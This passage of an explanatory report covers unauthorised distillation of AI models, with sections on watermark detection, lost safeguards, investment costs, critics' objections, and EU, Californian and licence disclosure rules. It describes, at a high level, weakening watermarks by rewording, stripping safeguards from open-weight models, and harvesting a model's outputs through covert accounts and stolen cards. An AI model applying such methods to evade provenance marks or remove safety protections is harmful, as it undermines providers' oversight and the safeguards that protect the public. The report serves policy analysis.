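The student's text is thus four standard deviations above normal, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests if the tokens were independent. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with real models in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They could detect training on watermarked instructions with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

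That error rate is much better defined than "high confidence", but a copier can weaken the mark by having another model reword the text. Z.AI's cleaning of Claude's reasoning might do this unintentionally. A watermark also shows where the text came from but not how it was obtained, since a student model could acquire the mark from transcripts bought from a reseller or from answers that customers had posted online. In its two reports, Anthropic attributed the campaigns using account data, infrastructure and information from other companies, not marks in the finished students.

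### Safeguards and investment

Providers argue that copied models are dangerous because they lack the original's protections. The experiments on lost refusals described earlier make this plausible, and some protections can't transfer at all. For example, Anthropic's safety classifiers are separate from the text Claude writes, so a student trained on that text doesn't get them. Anthropic also says its own research found that a student could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, but it published no figures for this.

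Students also lose refusals in authorised distillation, and the company that trains the student can add safeguards afterwards. The greater danger probably comes from releasing the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.AI's latest open model for a few thousand dollars of computing. That would be possible even if Z.AI had never used Claude. In a memo quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios says distillation lets companies "deliberately strip security protocols", though students can also lose them by accident.

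A teacher model's safeguards can limit what others copy from it. Z.AI tried to use Fable to train its models in cybersecurity but gave up because Fable's protections spoiled the results. It then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

The argument about investment is stronger in principle. The Apple researchers' scaling laws showed that distillation saves most when somebody else has paid for the teacher. At the $40 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, 800,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each would cost $160,000, far less than developing the ability to write them. The provider is paid for those tokens unless the buyer uses stolen cards or somebody else's API key, which Anthropic says is common.

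Nobody has published a good estimate of how much the accused companies gained. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the $5.6 million training cost often quoted for DeepSeek-V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The available numbers count exchanges rather than improvements in the student models, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that they don't measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole. Testing the claim that distillation is the core of a company's strategy would require training the same model with and without the copied data.

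ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is the nearest thing to a comparison. It reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. ByteDance is on neither the agencies' list nor Anthropic's. Its case suggests that a large Chinese developer can do without unauthorised distillation but progresses more slowly. ByteDance differs from its rivals in many other ways, so the size of the delay can't be estimated from this case.

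### What critics say

DeepSeek's own students learned to reason from text alone, though some critics doubt that text-only copying can matter much, because it lacks the teacher's probabilities. *Beyond Owls* found that text transmitted hidden traits far less efficiently than probabilities did, but a company that can collect 151 million exchanges can tolerate some inefficiency.

A second objection is that American companies distil models too. Anthropic agrees that AI companies "routinely distill their own models" to make cheaper versions, but that doesn't make it acceptable to distil someone else's model without permission. Stanford trained Alpaca on an OpenAI model's answers, which makes it a closer precedent, but its developers worked openly and for research. Neither case resembles using a covert network of thousands of accounts, so the objection is stronger against a general ban on distillation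 than against rules on fraud.

The providers are more vulnerable to the charge that they trained on other people's work. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of their books. The central issue was pirated copies, and the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. A Chinese company could argue by analogy that it may train on answers it has lawfully bought, but that argument wouldn't cover answers obtained through accounts opened with false identities and stolen cards.

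The analogy helps explain why providers rely so heavily on contracts. US copyright law gives little protection to text written entirely by a machine, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms generally give the customer whatever rights exist in the output. In its first accusation, Anthropic cited breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

### Must a developer name the teacher?

In the European Union, the provider of a general-purpose model must usually disclose whether it trained on another model's output. The AI Act requires the provider to publish a summary of the training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template's section on synthetic data covers data made for distillation. The provider must state whether it created such data, or had someone else create it, and whether the data was text, images or something else. It must name any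 general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, and give some information about other models it used, including its own unreleased ones.

The template doesn't require a developer to say whether the teacher's owner agreed. It also lets a developer be vague about transcripts bought from a vendor, which may belong in a different section because the developer didn't have them created. A company that hid its accounts from Anthropic might also leave Claude out of its summary.

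California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires less. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must publish a high-level summary of its training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, and state whether it used synthetic data generation. Explaining why it needed the synthetic data is optional. The law doesn't explicitly require developers to name the model that generated the data. A strict reading of "sources" might include the teacher model, but a developer could also name only the company that assembled the dataset. The law defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That definition fits the Distil Labs platform well, but it fits a collection of Claude's answers to customers' questions less clearly.

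Contracts can be stricter than either law. Since Llama 3.1, Meta's licence has required anyone who distributes a model trained on a Llama model's outputs to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. DeepSeek's licence for R1 permits distillation without any such condition.

Providers of closed models generally restrict what customers can use them to train. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using its services to train competing models, and OpenAI's forbid using outputs to develop models that compete with its own. OpenAI's 2025 business terms made an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer doesn't distribute them or sell access to them. Some services also let customers distil between a limited set of models. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, has offered to train a smaller model on a larger one's answers when both come from the same developer.

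The shop's complaint sorter would fit OpenAI's exception as long as the shop kept it for its own use. A student model that writes replies to customers isn't a classifier, so the shop would have to argue that the model doesn't compete with OpenAI's products, get permission, or use a teacher model whose licence allows this use.
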